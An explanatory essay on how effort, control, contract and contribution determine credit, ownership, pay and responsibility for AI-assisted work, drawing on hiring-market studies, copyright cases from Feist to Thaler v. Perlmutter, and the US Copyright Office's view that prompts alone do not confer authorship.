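# Credit, responsibility and reward for AI-assisted work

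## Why effort was used to judge contribution, and what AI changes

People have long relied partly on effort to decide whose name should go on a piece of work, who may sell it, who should earn what for it, and who must answer for its mistakes. Generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or computer code on request, lets a person do good work with little effort. Courts, employers, journals and philosophers have therefore started to look for other grounds, such as creative control, a contract, or a measure of how much each contributor added.

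Two hypothetical analysts, Ben and Ana, write equally good market reports. Ben works without AI and takes 40 hours. Ana uses AI and takes 4 hours, spending three instructing a model and reworking its drafts and one checking the result. Each report raises five questions: who made it, who owns it, who deserves praise for it, what its maker should earn, and who is responsible for any errors in it.

These questions are easy to answer for Ben. He made the report, deserves any praise for it, earns the fee and is responsible for the mistakes. He also owns it, unless he wrote it for an employer. Each of these answers can be disputed for Ana. A critic could argue that the model made most of her report, that nobody owns the passages it wrote, or that she has earned only a tenth of Ben's fee. A defender could reply that the client got the same report and should pay the same price.

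### Why effort worked as evidence

A client who buys a market report wants the report and usually doesn't care how many hours it took. Hours mattered because outsiders could use them to judge who did the work, how much of it they did, and how well, all of which are harder to observe. This worked because effort was visible, tracked output and skill, and was hard to fake.

Ben's manager could see him at his desk, read his drafts and watch him defend a forecast in a meeting. In *Nobody Did This*, a research workshop proposal, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) call this "witnessed contribution": colleagues can attribute work to someone, and challenge them on it, because they were there while it took shape.

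Outsiders could also use effort to estimate output. Two analysts with the same spreadsheet and the same library work at broadly similar speeds, so the one who puts in twice the hours will normally produce more. The link between effort and skill is less obvious, and the best evidence for it here comes from a hiring market. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for small projects and attach a short written proposal. Before large language models (the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT) came into wide use, workers who spent more effort wrote proposals that fitted the job more closely, and were also more likely to finish the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored than another raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less would have, on jobs where bids ran from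 $30 to $250.

Effort could last as a signal because it was hard to fake. Anyone who wanted to appear to have spent 40 hours on a report had to spend close to 40 hours on it. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Any freelancer could have written a careful proposal, but mostly the able ones did, because it took them less effort.

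People may also use effort as a shortcut when they judge quality. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues reported that participants thought better of a poem, paintings and a suit of armour when they believed that the maker had spent longer on them. By that pattern, a reader who knew how long each report had taken would rate Ben's above Ana's, although the two are equally good. The evidence for this well-known effect is mixed. *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work. In 2023 Ziano and colleagues replicated the result for the paintings but not for the poem, and a revised second test of the poem gave mixed results. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) found that participants drew different conclusions from the same information about effort, depending on whether the experimenters had brought to mind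 the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent.

### How AI weakens each reason

Ana's three hours of drafting happen in a chat window that nobody else sees. Her manager could ask for the log, but Imteyaz and colleagues doubt that it would help much. Many people now think a problem through with a model instead of bringing it a finished idea, so there was never a clear line between their part and the model's. Imteyaz and colleagues cite a study by Zindulka and colleagues in which workers often could not remember whether content had come from them or the AI, and did worst when the two had taken turns. Such a worker has what the proposal calls procedural ownership (she prompted, reviewed and accepted) but may lack substantive authorship, which would let her defend the work when a colleague challenges it.

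In one exercise at the planned workshop, participants get a final report, its drafts and a complete log of every exchange with the AI, and must work out who had the central idea and who should be held responsible if the main claim is wrong. The organisers expect the log to settle neither question. Other cases are easier. If Ana had used AI only to fix her grammar, a log would show that well enough. The proposal ends with a note in which its nine authors claim full authorship and say they used Claude and Grammarly to refine the language, though they also describe the limits of such statements.

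The link between hours and output has loosened most in software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors in its share-sale prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025 and just over 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, and the engineer who oversaw it estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The engineer's own hours would be almost useless as a measure of that output.

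Software is an extreme case, and an AI company is an extreme case within software, but the practice is spreading. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, with signs of AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The shift also extends beyond writing code. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reported in September that, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude now does 26% of the work of developing the company's new models, up from about zero in February.

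Effort is also easier to fake, since a polished text that once took an afternoon now takes seconds. Galdin and Silbert found that after language models spread, employers on Freelancer.com stopped paying much extra for well-tailored proposals, and a good proposal no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to involve less effort. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

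A second study of the same site, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), covers about 5.8 million bids over eight months of 2023, during which Freelancer.com gave paying members a button that wrote their cover letters. Employers could not see who had used it. The button helped weak writers more than strong ones, and the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. For Ben, this means that once readers cannot tell his kind of work from Ana's, his effort stops counting as evidence, even though it was real. Employers turned instead to workers' track records on the site, which are harder to fake and which newcomers do not have. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the months after the launch, so the evidence that letters became a weaker signal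 is much stronger than the evidence that the market was harmed.

Ana still put in some effort, but part of it moved to checking the AI's work, as in her fourth hour. *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI* (2025) describes a survey in which people reported spending less effort on gathering information and more on verifying the AI's output towards the end of a task. Time spent on the AI's output can matter a good deal. On Freelancer.com, most people sent the AI's letter with little or no editing, but when the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on the draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted bids. This is a correlation, and workers may simply have taken more care over jobs that suited them.

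Outsiders find it harder to judge an hour of checking than an hour of writing, because good checking often leaves no trace. Checking is also easy to skip. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews research on knowledge workers and concludes that users often disengage when critical reading of AI output matters most.

People still hold AI use against one another. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers scored the profiles of 20 other workers. Each profile gave the person's accuracy on an earlier job and how heavily they had relied on AI, and the scorers earned money for predicting performance on the next job. They gave heavier AI users lower scores, even though someone had judged their own AI use too. The scorers may have been making a sensible guess about skill, since accuracy achieved with a lot of help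 is weaker evidence of a person's own ability. They may also have been expressing disapproval, which would produce the same low scores.

### Seven terms that effort used to hold together

While effort served as a guide to everything, nobody had much need to keep the following things apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | The time, exertion or sacrifice a person puts into a piece of work, whatever comes of it | Ben's 40 hours, Ana's 4 |
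| Contribution | The difference a person or thing makes to the finished work or its value | What Ana's report would lack without Ana, or without the model |
| Control | The power to decide the words, lines or sounds of a work, as distinct from its idea | Ben chose every sentence; Ana chose some and accepted others |
| Credit | Recognition for a good result, by name, praise or reputation | Whose name is on the cover |
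| Accountability | The duty to explain, correct and bear the consequences of a piece of work | Who takes the client's call about a wrong figure |
| Ownership | The legal right to use and sell a work and to stop others from copying it | Who may sell the report to a second client |
| Reward | Pay, prizes or exclusive rights that people receive for work | The fee, or a bonus |

Well before AI, the person who did the work did not always get the credit or own the result. A ghostwriter supplies the effort and most of the control for a fee, while someone else takes the credit. Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter, acknowledged late in life that he had drafted most chapters of *Profiles in Courage*, the book that won Kennedy alone a Pulitzer Prize in 1957. Employers routinely own what their staff write, and United States copyright law even treats the employer as the author. The US Supreme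 Court also held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that labour alone earns no copyright.

Luck can make a person's contribution much larger or smaller than their effort. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a stray mould on one of his culture dishes was killing the bacteria around it. More than a decade later, Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford did most of the long work of turning penicillin into a drug. Fleming, Florey and Chain shared a Nobel Prize. Many other scientists have worked just as hard but contributed almost nothing because their projects failed.

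Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of code text that Claude wrote, and Claude's contribution in the sense of the table could be higher or lower. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that the prospectus never defines a "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole batch of changes, and that readers cannot tell how much of the code went into use without human retouching. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review, and an engineer who writes no lines but picks the right problem may account for a large part of a program's value. The company also warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

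*AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports interviews with eight IT workers, six of whom expected people to go on appreciating their work as AI use became normal. One of the six reasoned that nobody would credit an AI, while "the accountability and ownership still stays with us". The other two expected less appreciation because colleagues would assume that AI had guided them. Half of the service workers interviewed also expected less recognition. These are small numbers and guesses about the future, but the IT worker's remark is notable because it assigns accountability and ownership to people without mentioning effort.

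### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose Ana's report gives the size of a market as ten times its real value. The model introduced the error, Ana missed it in an hour of checking, and a client lost money by relying on the figure. The question "Who is responsible?" could mean four different things.

If an analyst, Ana, sends a report containing an AI model's error and the error causes a loss, asking who is responsible could mean asking who or what caused the loss. Both the model's output and Ana's decision to send the report did. It could mean asking who is to blame, which depends on whether Ana was careless or the error would have fooled any competent analyst. It could mean asking whose duty it was to catch the mistake, and the firm may have given that job to a reviewer who never opened the file. Or it could mean asking who has to pay, which may be Ana's employer, even though it did nothing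 wrong.

This division goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and writers on AI safety have taken it up. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian harm from military AI, reproduces a version that adds a fifth sense, "virtue responsibility", which concerns how trustworthy a person or organisation is in general. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) divides blame further, separating the claim that an outcome is attributable to Ana, meaning that she is in some sense its author, from the claim that others may fairly sanction her for it. Accountability, as the table defines it, spans the four senses. It includes a duty to explain and correct, and may include having to pay.

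Writers disagree about how the senses of responsibility connect. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causing a harm as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), on systems whose failure can injure people, allows that someone can be vicariously responsible, meaning answerable for another's act, without having contributed to the harm. The ordinary case of an employer who pays for an employee's mistake fits the second view better, unless hiring the person counts as a cause of the harm.

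*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* holds that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, so they can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. On that view, the model caused the wrong figure and getting it right was part of its task, but only a person or a firm could have a duty to catch the error.

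## Why copyright law does not reward labour alone

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy and sell a work. Until 1991, some American courts gave it to people simply because they had worked hard. The English philosopher John Locke famously defended the intuition behind those rulings in his *Second Treatise* (1689), where he wanted to explain how one person could come to own part of a world that God had given to everyone in common.

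Locke argued that people own their bodies and therefore their labour. On his account, someone who gathers acorns in a wood joins that labour to the acorns, so nobody else can then take them without taking the labour too. Locke thought the acorns became the gatherer's when he picked them up, because if that did not make them his, carrying them home or boiling them could not either. He added that the gatherer must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

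In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked why mixing something you own with something you don't should make you gain the second thing rather than lose the first. If a man pours a can of tomato juice into the sea and it spreads evenly through the water, he seems to have wasted his juice, and he doesn't own the sea. Nozick then considered a more plausible view, that labour earns ownership because it makes things more valuable. But labour can also make things worse, as when someone paints a piece of driftwood pink. Where labour does improve a thing, Nozick asked why the worker should own the whole thing and not just the added value.

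Robert Nozick asked whether pouring his tomato juice into the sea would make the sea his, and why labour should entitle someone to a whole object rather than just the value they added. *John Locke*, an essay on a libertarian website, replies that tomato juice is not labour. Locke thought of labour as inseparable from the person and as people's only means of staying alive, so nobody can pour it away. This answers the question about the sea but not the one about added value, because a person could also live on a share of what they improve.

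Locke's argument that labour earns ownership was about food and land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* describes how later writers extended it to ideas, where one part of it works better because writing a poem leaves everyone else free to write poems. The entry also records an objection from the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that if the first person's labour on a thing earns ownership, the second person's labour on it should earn as much. Judges faced a practical version of this problem when one publisher copied another's facts and then did further work on them.

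### The sweat of the brow doctrine

In *Kelly v. Morris* (1866), the defendant had copied a rival's directory and then sent canvassers from door to door to check the entries. Where nobody was at home, he printed the copied entry. The English judge ruled that a later compiler had to start again from the original sources. Someone writing a road book "must count the milestones for himself" and could use an earlier book only to verify his own results.

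American judges took up the rule. The leading case was *Jeweler's Circular Pub. Co. v. Keystone Pub. Co* (1922), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled on a book of jewellers' trade marks that a rival had used in a larger index. The court accepted that the book's 1,250 illustrations might not individually qualify for copyright. It protected the book as a whole because labour had gone into it, and required nothing "more than industrious collection". On this view, a man who walked through a town writing down the residents' names, occupations and street numbers became the author of that material.

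The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in *Leon v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1937). Fred and Dagmar Leon had re-sorted the San Francisco and East Bay telephone directories by number, so that readers could look up a number and find out whose it was. The telephone company showed that its directories held 257,778 listings and had cost $295,222 to produce, and that its directory department employed a hundred people. The judges thought it obvious from this evidence that the work took skill and original research. They upheld an order for the Leons to destroy their copies, even though the company had never published a directory sorted by number.

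Under these rulings a rival could still collect the same facts independently, so a follower of Locke could argue that "enough, and as good" remained for others. But several people had to do the same work, with no gain to readers.

### Feist v. Rural

The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in the United States with *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural had a telephone monopoly in part of northwest Kansas, and state regulations required it to publish a directory every year. It gave the directory away and earned money from advertisements in the yellow pages. Feist published a larger directory covering 11 telephone areas and competed for the same advertisers. It offered to pay all 11 telephone companies for their listings. Only Rural refused, and a trial court later found that it did so to extend its monopoly to advertising.

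Feist used Rural's listings anyway. It discarded those outside its area and hired staff to check the remaining 4,935 and add details such as street addresses. Even so, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's, including four fake ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. Rural argued that Feist's staff should have gone from door to door or run a telephone survey, and two lower courts agreed.

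The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion rested on the clause of the Constitution that allows Congress to give "Authors" exclusive rights in their "Writings". Relying on two nineteenth-century decisions, she read those words as requiring originality, which means that the author must have created the work independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Very little creativity is needed, and the work need not be new. Two poets who independently write identical poems both have copyright. But because the originality requirement comes from the Constitution, Congress could not have removed it by changing the copyright statute.

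O'Connor's other reason was that nobody is the author of a fact. Census takers don't create the population figures they report, and Rural's subscribers would have had the same names, towns and numbers even if Rural had never printed a directory. A compiler can own copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but O'Connor called that protection "thin", because anyone may take the facts and arrange them differently. Rural's listings did not qualify even for that, because they gave the most basic information about every subscriber in alphabetical order, an arrangement O'Connor described as "practically inevitable".

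O'Connor conceded that letting others use a compiler's labour without payment "may seem unfair", but she answered that copyright's main purpose is to promote the progress of science and the arts, not to reward authors' labour. People make progress by building on facts that others have published, and a rule that forces them to gather the same facts again wastes effort. She added that the decision did not demean Rural's work, since "copyright rewards originality, not effort".

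This answer concerns the purpose of copyright and leaves Locke's claim largely unaddressed. Someone could accept all of it and still think that Feist owed Rural something. Rural was also an easy party to rule against. The law required it to publish the directory, and it collected the names and addresses in the course of selling telephone service, so it would have kept producing the directory without copyright. A firm whose only product is a list that is expensive to compile has a stronger complaint, but *Feist* gives it no more protection than Rural got.

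### The same question in other countries

In *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada looked for a middle way between rewarding labour alone and requiring creativity. Legal publishers had sued a law library for photocopying their books. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin rejected the sweat of the brow standard, which she traced to a Lockean theory that authors deserve a reward for their efforts. She also thought that requiring creativity was too strict. The Canadian test requires an exercise of "skill and judgment", where skill means using knowledge or practised ability and judgment means comparing different possible options. The exercise must not be purely mechanical, so changing a work's font would not be enough. The publishers' materials passed the test, but the publishers lost because the library's copying was fair dealing for research.

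The Supreme Court of India adopted much the same test in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2007), a dispute over edited law reports. It refused to protect routine corrections and added citations, but protected the editors' division of judgments into numbered paragraphs and their notes on which judges had dissented, because those tasks required legal knowledge and judgment.

Australia changed its position most sharply. In 2002 its Full Federal Court held that the labour of gathering listings could support copyright in the white pages published by Telstra, the national telephone company. In *IceTV Pty Ltd & Anor v Nine Network Australia Pty Ltd* (2009), the High Court found that an electronic television guide did not infringe Nine's copyright by taking programme times and titles partly from published guides based on Nine's schedules. *Originality, joint authorship and databases post IceTV*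 reads the decision as effectively replacing sweat of the brow with a test of "intellectual activity".

A year later the Full Federal Court refused copyright to Telstra's directories, for a reason that matters more for AI than anything in *Feist*. Software had done most of the work of putting the directories into their final form, and the people who ran the software had not shaped that form themselves, so the judges could find no human author for it.

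To be protected by copyright in the European Union, a work must be its "author's own intellectual creation". *Infopaq* (2009) concerned a Danish firm that stored and printed eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles. The EU's Court of Justice held that even an extract that short could qualify if it expressed the writer's own choices. In *Football Dataco v. Yahoo! UK* (2012), the same court accepted that drawing up a season's fixtures for the English and Scottish football leagues took a lot of labour and skill, but held that this did not justify copyright protection unless the maker had also made free and creative choices in selecting or arranging the data.

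British courts had long asked whether an author had used sufficient skill and labour. In *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023), a case about charts displayed by options-trading software, the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had been wrong to use that test and applied the European one instead, although Britain had left the EU. The charts still met the European test, though their degree of creativity was low.

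Judge and Gervais, who compared standards of originality across countries, discuss an earlier suggestion that most major legal systems were converging on something like O'Connor's modicum of creativity, under different names and with a somewhat higher bar in some places. The later European and British rulings fit that suggestion, but parts of the older rule remain. McLachlin wrote that skill and judgment necessarily involve "intellectual effort", so a Canadian author still needs the kind of effort that goes into making a choice. In Britain, databases from before late March 1996 that already had copyright under the old test keep it for the rest of its term.

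### What protects labour instead

A legislature can protect investment without calling the investor an author. The EU did this in 1996 with its database right. For 15 years, the maker of a database can stop others from taking substantial parts of it if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The maker does not have to show any creativity.

The Court of Justice limited the database right in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004). The Board organised British racing and spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, owners, jockeys and races. William Hill, a bookmaker, displayed lists of runners from the database on a betting website. The court held that "obtaining" data means finding and collecting material that already exists, so money spent creating the data does not count. The Board had created the lists of runners itself by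 deciding which horses would run in each race.

The right favours the collector over the creator because its aim was to encourage people to gather and store existing information. The Board would have drawn up its lists anyway to hold races. Rural might have run into the same difficulty, because it assigned its subscribers' telephone numbers. It is doubtful that the right achieves its aim. In 2005 the European Commission reviewed it and called its economic effect unproven.

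The United States has no such right, but it does have a narrow rule against misappropriation. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), INS copied AP's war reports from early newspaper editions and public bulletin boards and sold them to its own customers. The Supreme Court agreed that copyright did not cover the news itself, but ruled for AP, holding that a competitor may not take news for profit while it is still fresh, although readers may repeat it freely. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the money and labour spent on a product of the mind were not enough to make it property.

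His view has largely prevailed. The misappropriation rule survives only in the law of some states. A 1997 appeals court ruling on basketball scores confined it mainly to time-sensitive information that is costly to gather, where a direct competitor's copying would destroy the incentive to gather it. The database right and the misappropriation rule both protect an investment against someone who would otherwise take its results, rather than rewarding the hours worked.

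### Toil and genius in patent law

Patent law also came to disregard effort, but whereas American copyright law had rewarded labour too readily, patent law for a while threatened to penalise it. In *Cuno v. Automatic Devices* (1941), a case about a cigar lighter for cars, the Supreme Court wrote that a patentable device must reveal a "flash of creative genius". An inventor who had reached the same device through years of patient testing might have been refused a patent.

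Under section 103 of title 35 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in the Patent Act of 1952, an invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The way someone made the invention does not count against it. According to the official note to the section, it does not matter whether the invention came from "long toil and experimentation or from a flash of genius".

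Effort kept a small role as evidence. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed judges to consider whether others had tried and failed to solve the same problem, since a solution that many skilled people had failed to find was probably not obvious. Only other people's effort counts here, and how long the successful inventor took still does not affect whether the invention is obvious.

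### Quick work and slow work

Under all these copyright rules, a work can qualify however little time it took. A photographer may frame a street scene in one second. An American appeals court said in 1951 that a copyist's bad eyesight, or a jolt from a clap of thunder, could produce a variation distinctive enough to protect. Work that took a long time can also fail to qualify. After *Feist*, the hundred staff and $295,222 that the telephone company used would not give it copyright in its subscribers' names and numbers.

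Suppose Ben spent 30 of his 40 hours collecting sales figures. A competitor may reprint the figures without paying him. Copyright protects his sentences, and perhaps his choice and arrangement of the figures if he used some imagination. Working faster with AI does not weaken Ana's claim. She has as much right as Ben to the sentences she wrote herself, though not necessarily to those the model wrote.

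### From facts to AI outputs

*Feist* alone can't settle the status of the AI-written sentences in Ana's report, because half of its reasoning doesn't fit them. Rural's listings existed before Rural printed them, whereas a paragraph in Ana's report did not exist until she asked for it. Copyright in the paragraph also wouldn't stop anyone from stating the same facts in other words. Even if the paragraph was already latent in the model, that wouldn't show that Ana merely found it, since every novel is in some sense latent in the alphabet and novelists are still authors. The comparison between a routine AI answer and Rural's alphabetical order is stronger. If the model would give nearly the same paragraph to anyone who asked, the paragraph is close to inevitable and hardly shows anyone's creativity.

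The requirement that a work originate with its author carries over much better to AI-assisted work. Rural worked hard on listings that did not originate with it. A person who spends all night rewording instructions to a model has also worked hard, but the hours don't show that the resulting words are hers, and the US Copyright Office takes this view of repeated prompting. Under *Feist*, she therefore can't claim the copyright because she worked for it, but she can still argue that her instructions determined what the text says. That argument is about her control over the expression, so the time she took is irrelevant to it.

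Locke's theory would not clearly favour her either. He thought that the grass his horse had bitten and the turf his servant had cut belonged to him, so a Lockean could treat the model's work as the work of whoever employs it. But Ana only rents the model, and its developer could claim the work on the same grounds. Locke also insisted that the value of a loaf of bread includes the labour of the people who made the plough and the oven. For an AI model, that would include the labour of the many writers whose text it was trained on. Locke was explaining where value comes from and did not conclude that the ploughmaker owns the bread, but the ploughmaker had presumably been paid. Nozick imagined people who make things as effortlessly as the cartoon characters in *Yellow Submarine* trail flowers, and wondered whether they would have a weaker claim to what they made. He didn't answer, and the worry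 has force only if labour earns property because it is unpleasant.

O'Connor's appeal to progress depends on how much time and money a work takes to produce. If Ana can produce a report in four hours, she needs less encouragement to write one than Ben does, so the case for giving her exclusive rights is weaker. How much protection people need to create things is an empirical question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the answer seems to vary by industry.

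The European database right could protect some expensive AI-assisted work, such as a large collection of published prices that a firm gathered with AI and paid people to verify. It would probably not cover data the model generated, because of the horse-racing ruling. Even for the collected prices, the firm would have to show a substantial investment, which copyright does not require, and this will become harder as AI gets better at collecting and checking data.

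## United States rulings: authorship as human control over expression

After *Feist*, Ana's remaining argument for owning the sentences the model wrote is that her instructions determined what they say. The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, gives the fullest official account of how American law treats that argument in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It concluded that a person can own AI output only where they determined enough of its expressive elements.

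Expressive elements are a work's particular words, lines or sounds, as distinct from its ideas. If Ana gave the model the argument that heat pump sales fell because a subsidy ended, and the model chose the sentences, she supplied the idea but not the expression.

### Photographs and commissions

The test goes back to *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony, a New York portrait photographer, had taken a picture of Oscar Wilde, and a printing company sold copies of it. The company argued that a photograph is the product of a machine and has no author. The Supreme Court answered that an author is the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and that Congress may protect photographs so far as they represent the photographer's own conceptions. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression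 he wanted. The Court held that he was the photograph's author because those decisions were visible in it.

In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit federal appeals court, read *Sarony* as protecting a photograph only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about pose, lighting, background and so on. The case concerned digital models of Toyota cars that had each taken 80 to 100 hours to make. Gorsuch held that the models had no copyright because they only reproduced the shapes of the cars.

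Courts have asked a similar question when one person directs another. In a 1991 case, a man gave a printing firm a set of maps and detailed instructions for combining them. He was the author of the combined map, because the printer had only "rote or mechanical transcription" left to do. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman who had told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author, because the programmers wrote it. Most people who prompt an AI system seem to be in a position more like hers than his.

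### Thaler v. Perlmutter

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the Creativity Machine, a system he had built, as its author and himself as its owner, and wrote on the form that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused the application. A trial court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed in March 2025.

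In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Patricia Millett (2025) based the appeals court's decision on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976, which does not define "author". Under the Act, authors own their copyright as soon as the work exists, so they must be able to own property. The copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can inherit some of the author's rights. Owners must sign a document to transfer a copyright. Other provisions refer to an author's nationality or domicile, and to the intentions of joint authors. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people own and repair.

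Millett argued that the provisions taken together make sense only if authors are human. She did not think that every author must fit every provision. Many authors have no children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that had copyright although the law barred them from owning it. Thaler pointed out that companies can count as authors of their employees' work, but Millett noted that under the Act the employer is only "considered" the author.

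Millett also relied on history. In 1966 the Copyright Office raised the question of whether a computer could be an author, and in 1973 it formally required a human author. In 1978 a commission set up by Congress reported that a computer was "an inert instrument" which did only what people directed it to do. That describes an image generator poorly, but the change in technology doesn't help Thaler much, because Millett used the commission's view as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976. It is also harder for users to claim what a machine makes when the machine is less like an inert instrument.

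Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider this argument because, Millett held, he had waived it by not raising it with the Copyright Office. He had told the Office more than once that the picture lacked traditional human authorship, and he did not claim to have directed the machine until he reached the trial court. Millett also left undecided whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not give copyright to machines even by changing the Act.

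Under the ruling, a machine cannot be an author, but the ruling does not settle how much a person must do to be one. Millett wrote that people can have copyright in work they made with the help of AI, and described the eligible author as the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on a legal blog, concludes from this that the requirement will have little practical effect, since users can name themselves as the author. That would be right if using AI were enough to make someone an author, but Millett did not say that it is, and the Copyright Office thinks it isn't.

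Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to IPWatchdog's *Thaler Tells SCOTUS Refusing Copyright to AI-Generated Works Endangers Photo Copyrights, Too* (2025), his petition argued that the Office had made human authorship the essential requirement for copyright, while the Court's precedents require originality, and that this also threatened copyright in photographs. The Court declined on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. The argument about photographs is somewhat persuasive for images from a security camera that nobody aims, but much less so for the work of photographers who make the sort of choices Sarony made.

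### Why prompts alone are not enough

In its January 2025 report, the Copyright Office addressed the question that *Thaler* left open. It had received more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on whether AI output can have copyright. The Office distinguished AI that helps a person express something from AI that replaces the person. Using AI to remove a crowd from a film scene, or to suggest ideas for a song that the musician then writes, does not affect copyright. If the system makes expressive choices, the Office looks at what the person contributed.

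*Copyright Office Solidifies Stance Copyrightability AI Generated Works*, a commentary by the law firm Perkins Coie, objects that the Office never explains this distinction. A tool that removes an unwanted object has to generate whatever fills the space, and the user has no more control over the result than someone who types a prompt. The criticism is fair. It matters little for a small patch in a photograph taken by a person, but it would matter more if such patches made up most of a picture.

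The Office's main conclusion was that prompts alone do not give users enough control, given the technology generally available at the time. It regards prompts as instructions that convey ideas, and the system determines how to carry them out, however detailed they are. To show this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather. The picture had the cat and the pipe but not the detailed wood that the prompt also requested. The system determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the prompt had not mentioned, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. Some systems also rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, which adds another step between the user's words and the result.

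Some commenters told the Office that revising a prompt dozens or hundreds of times, as many users do, should count toward authorship. The Office answered that effort is irrelevant under *Feist* and that a revised prompt works the same way as the original. The user is "re-rolling" the dice, which produces more pictures to choose from but adds no control over how the system makes any of them.

Commenters also compared AI users to the painter Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint without controlling where every drop landed. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, number of layers, depth of texture and placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. It treated wildlife photography the same way. A photographer who leaves a camera in a forest doesn't know when a deer will walk past, but does choose the angle, position, speed and exposure. On this view,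 an author can leave a lot to chance as long as they limit the possible results.

The last argument was that a user becomes the author by accepting a picture as their own. The law professor Daniel Gervais replied that someone who walks into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, does not become its painter. The Office agreed that choosing one output from several that the user did not control is not authorship.

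### What does count

The US Copyright Office accepted three ways a person can contribute enough to an AI-assisted work to own the copyright in part of it. In one, the person gives the system something of their own that remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with flowers by hand, gave the drawing to an AI system and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. The Office registered the picture, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the parts of Kashtanova's drawing still visible in it. It refused another applicant, who had used AI to give his photograph the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the output did not clearly show his own work.

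This category matters for writers too. One commenter gave the example of a person who writes a story in the first person and asks an AI system to change it to the third person. If Ana wrote rough paragraphs and the model polished them, she would keep copyright in whatever of her own expression remained.

A person can also claim copyright in a creative selection and arrangement of AI material. Kashtanova had earlier registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without saying that its pictures came from Midjourney, which makes images from text. When the Office found out, it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one in February 2023. The new registration covered the text Kashtanova wrote and the selection and arrangement of pictures and words. It did not cover the individual pictures, although Kashtanova described entering hundreds or thousands of prompts to get them. A rival could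 not copy a page of the comic but could probably reuse one of its pictures. The Office generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements.

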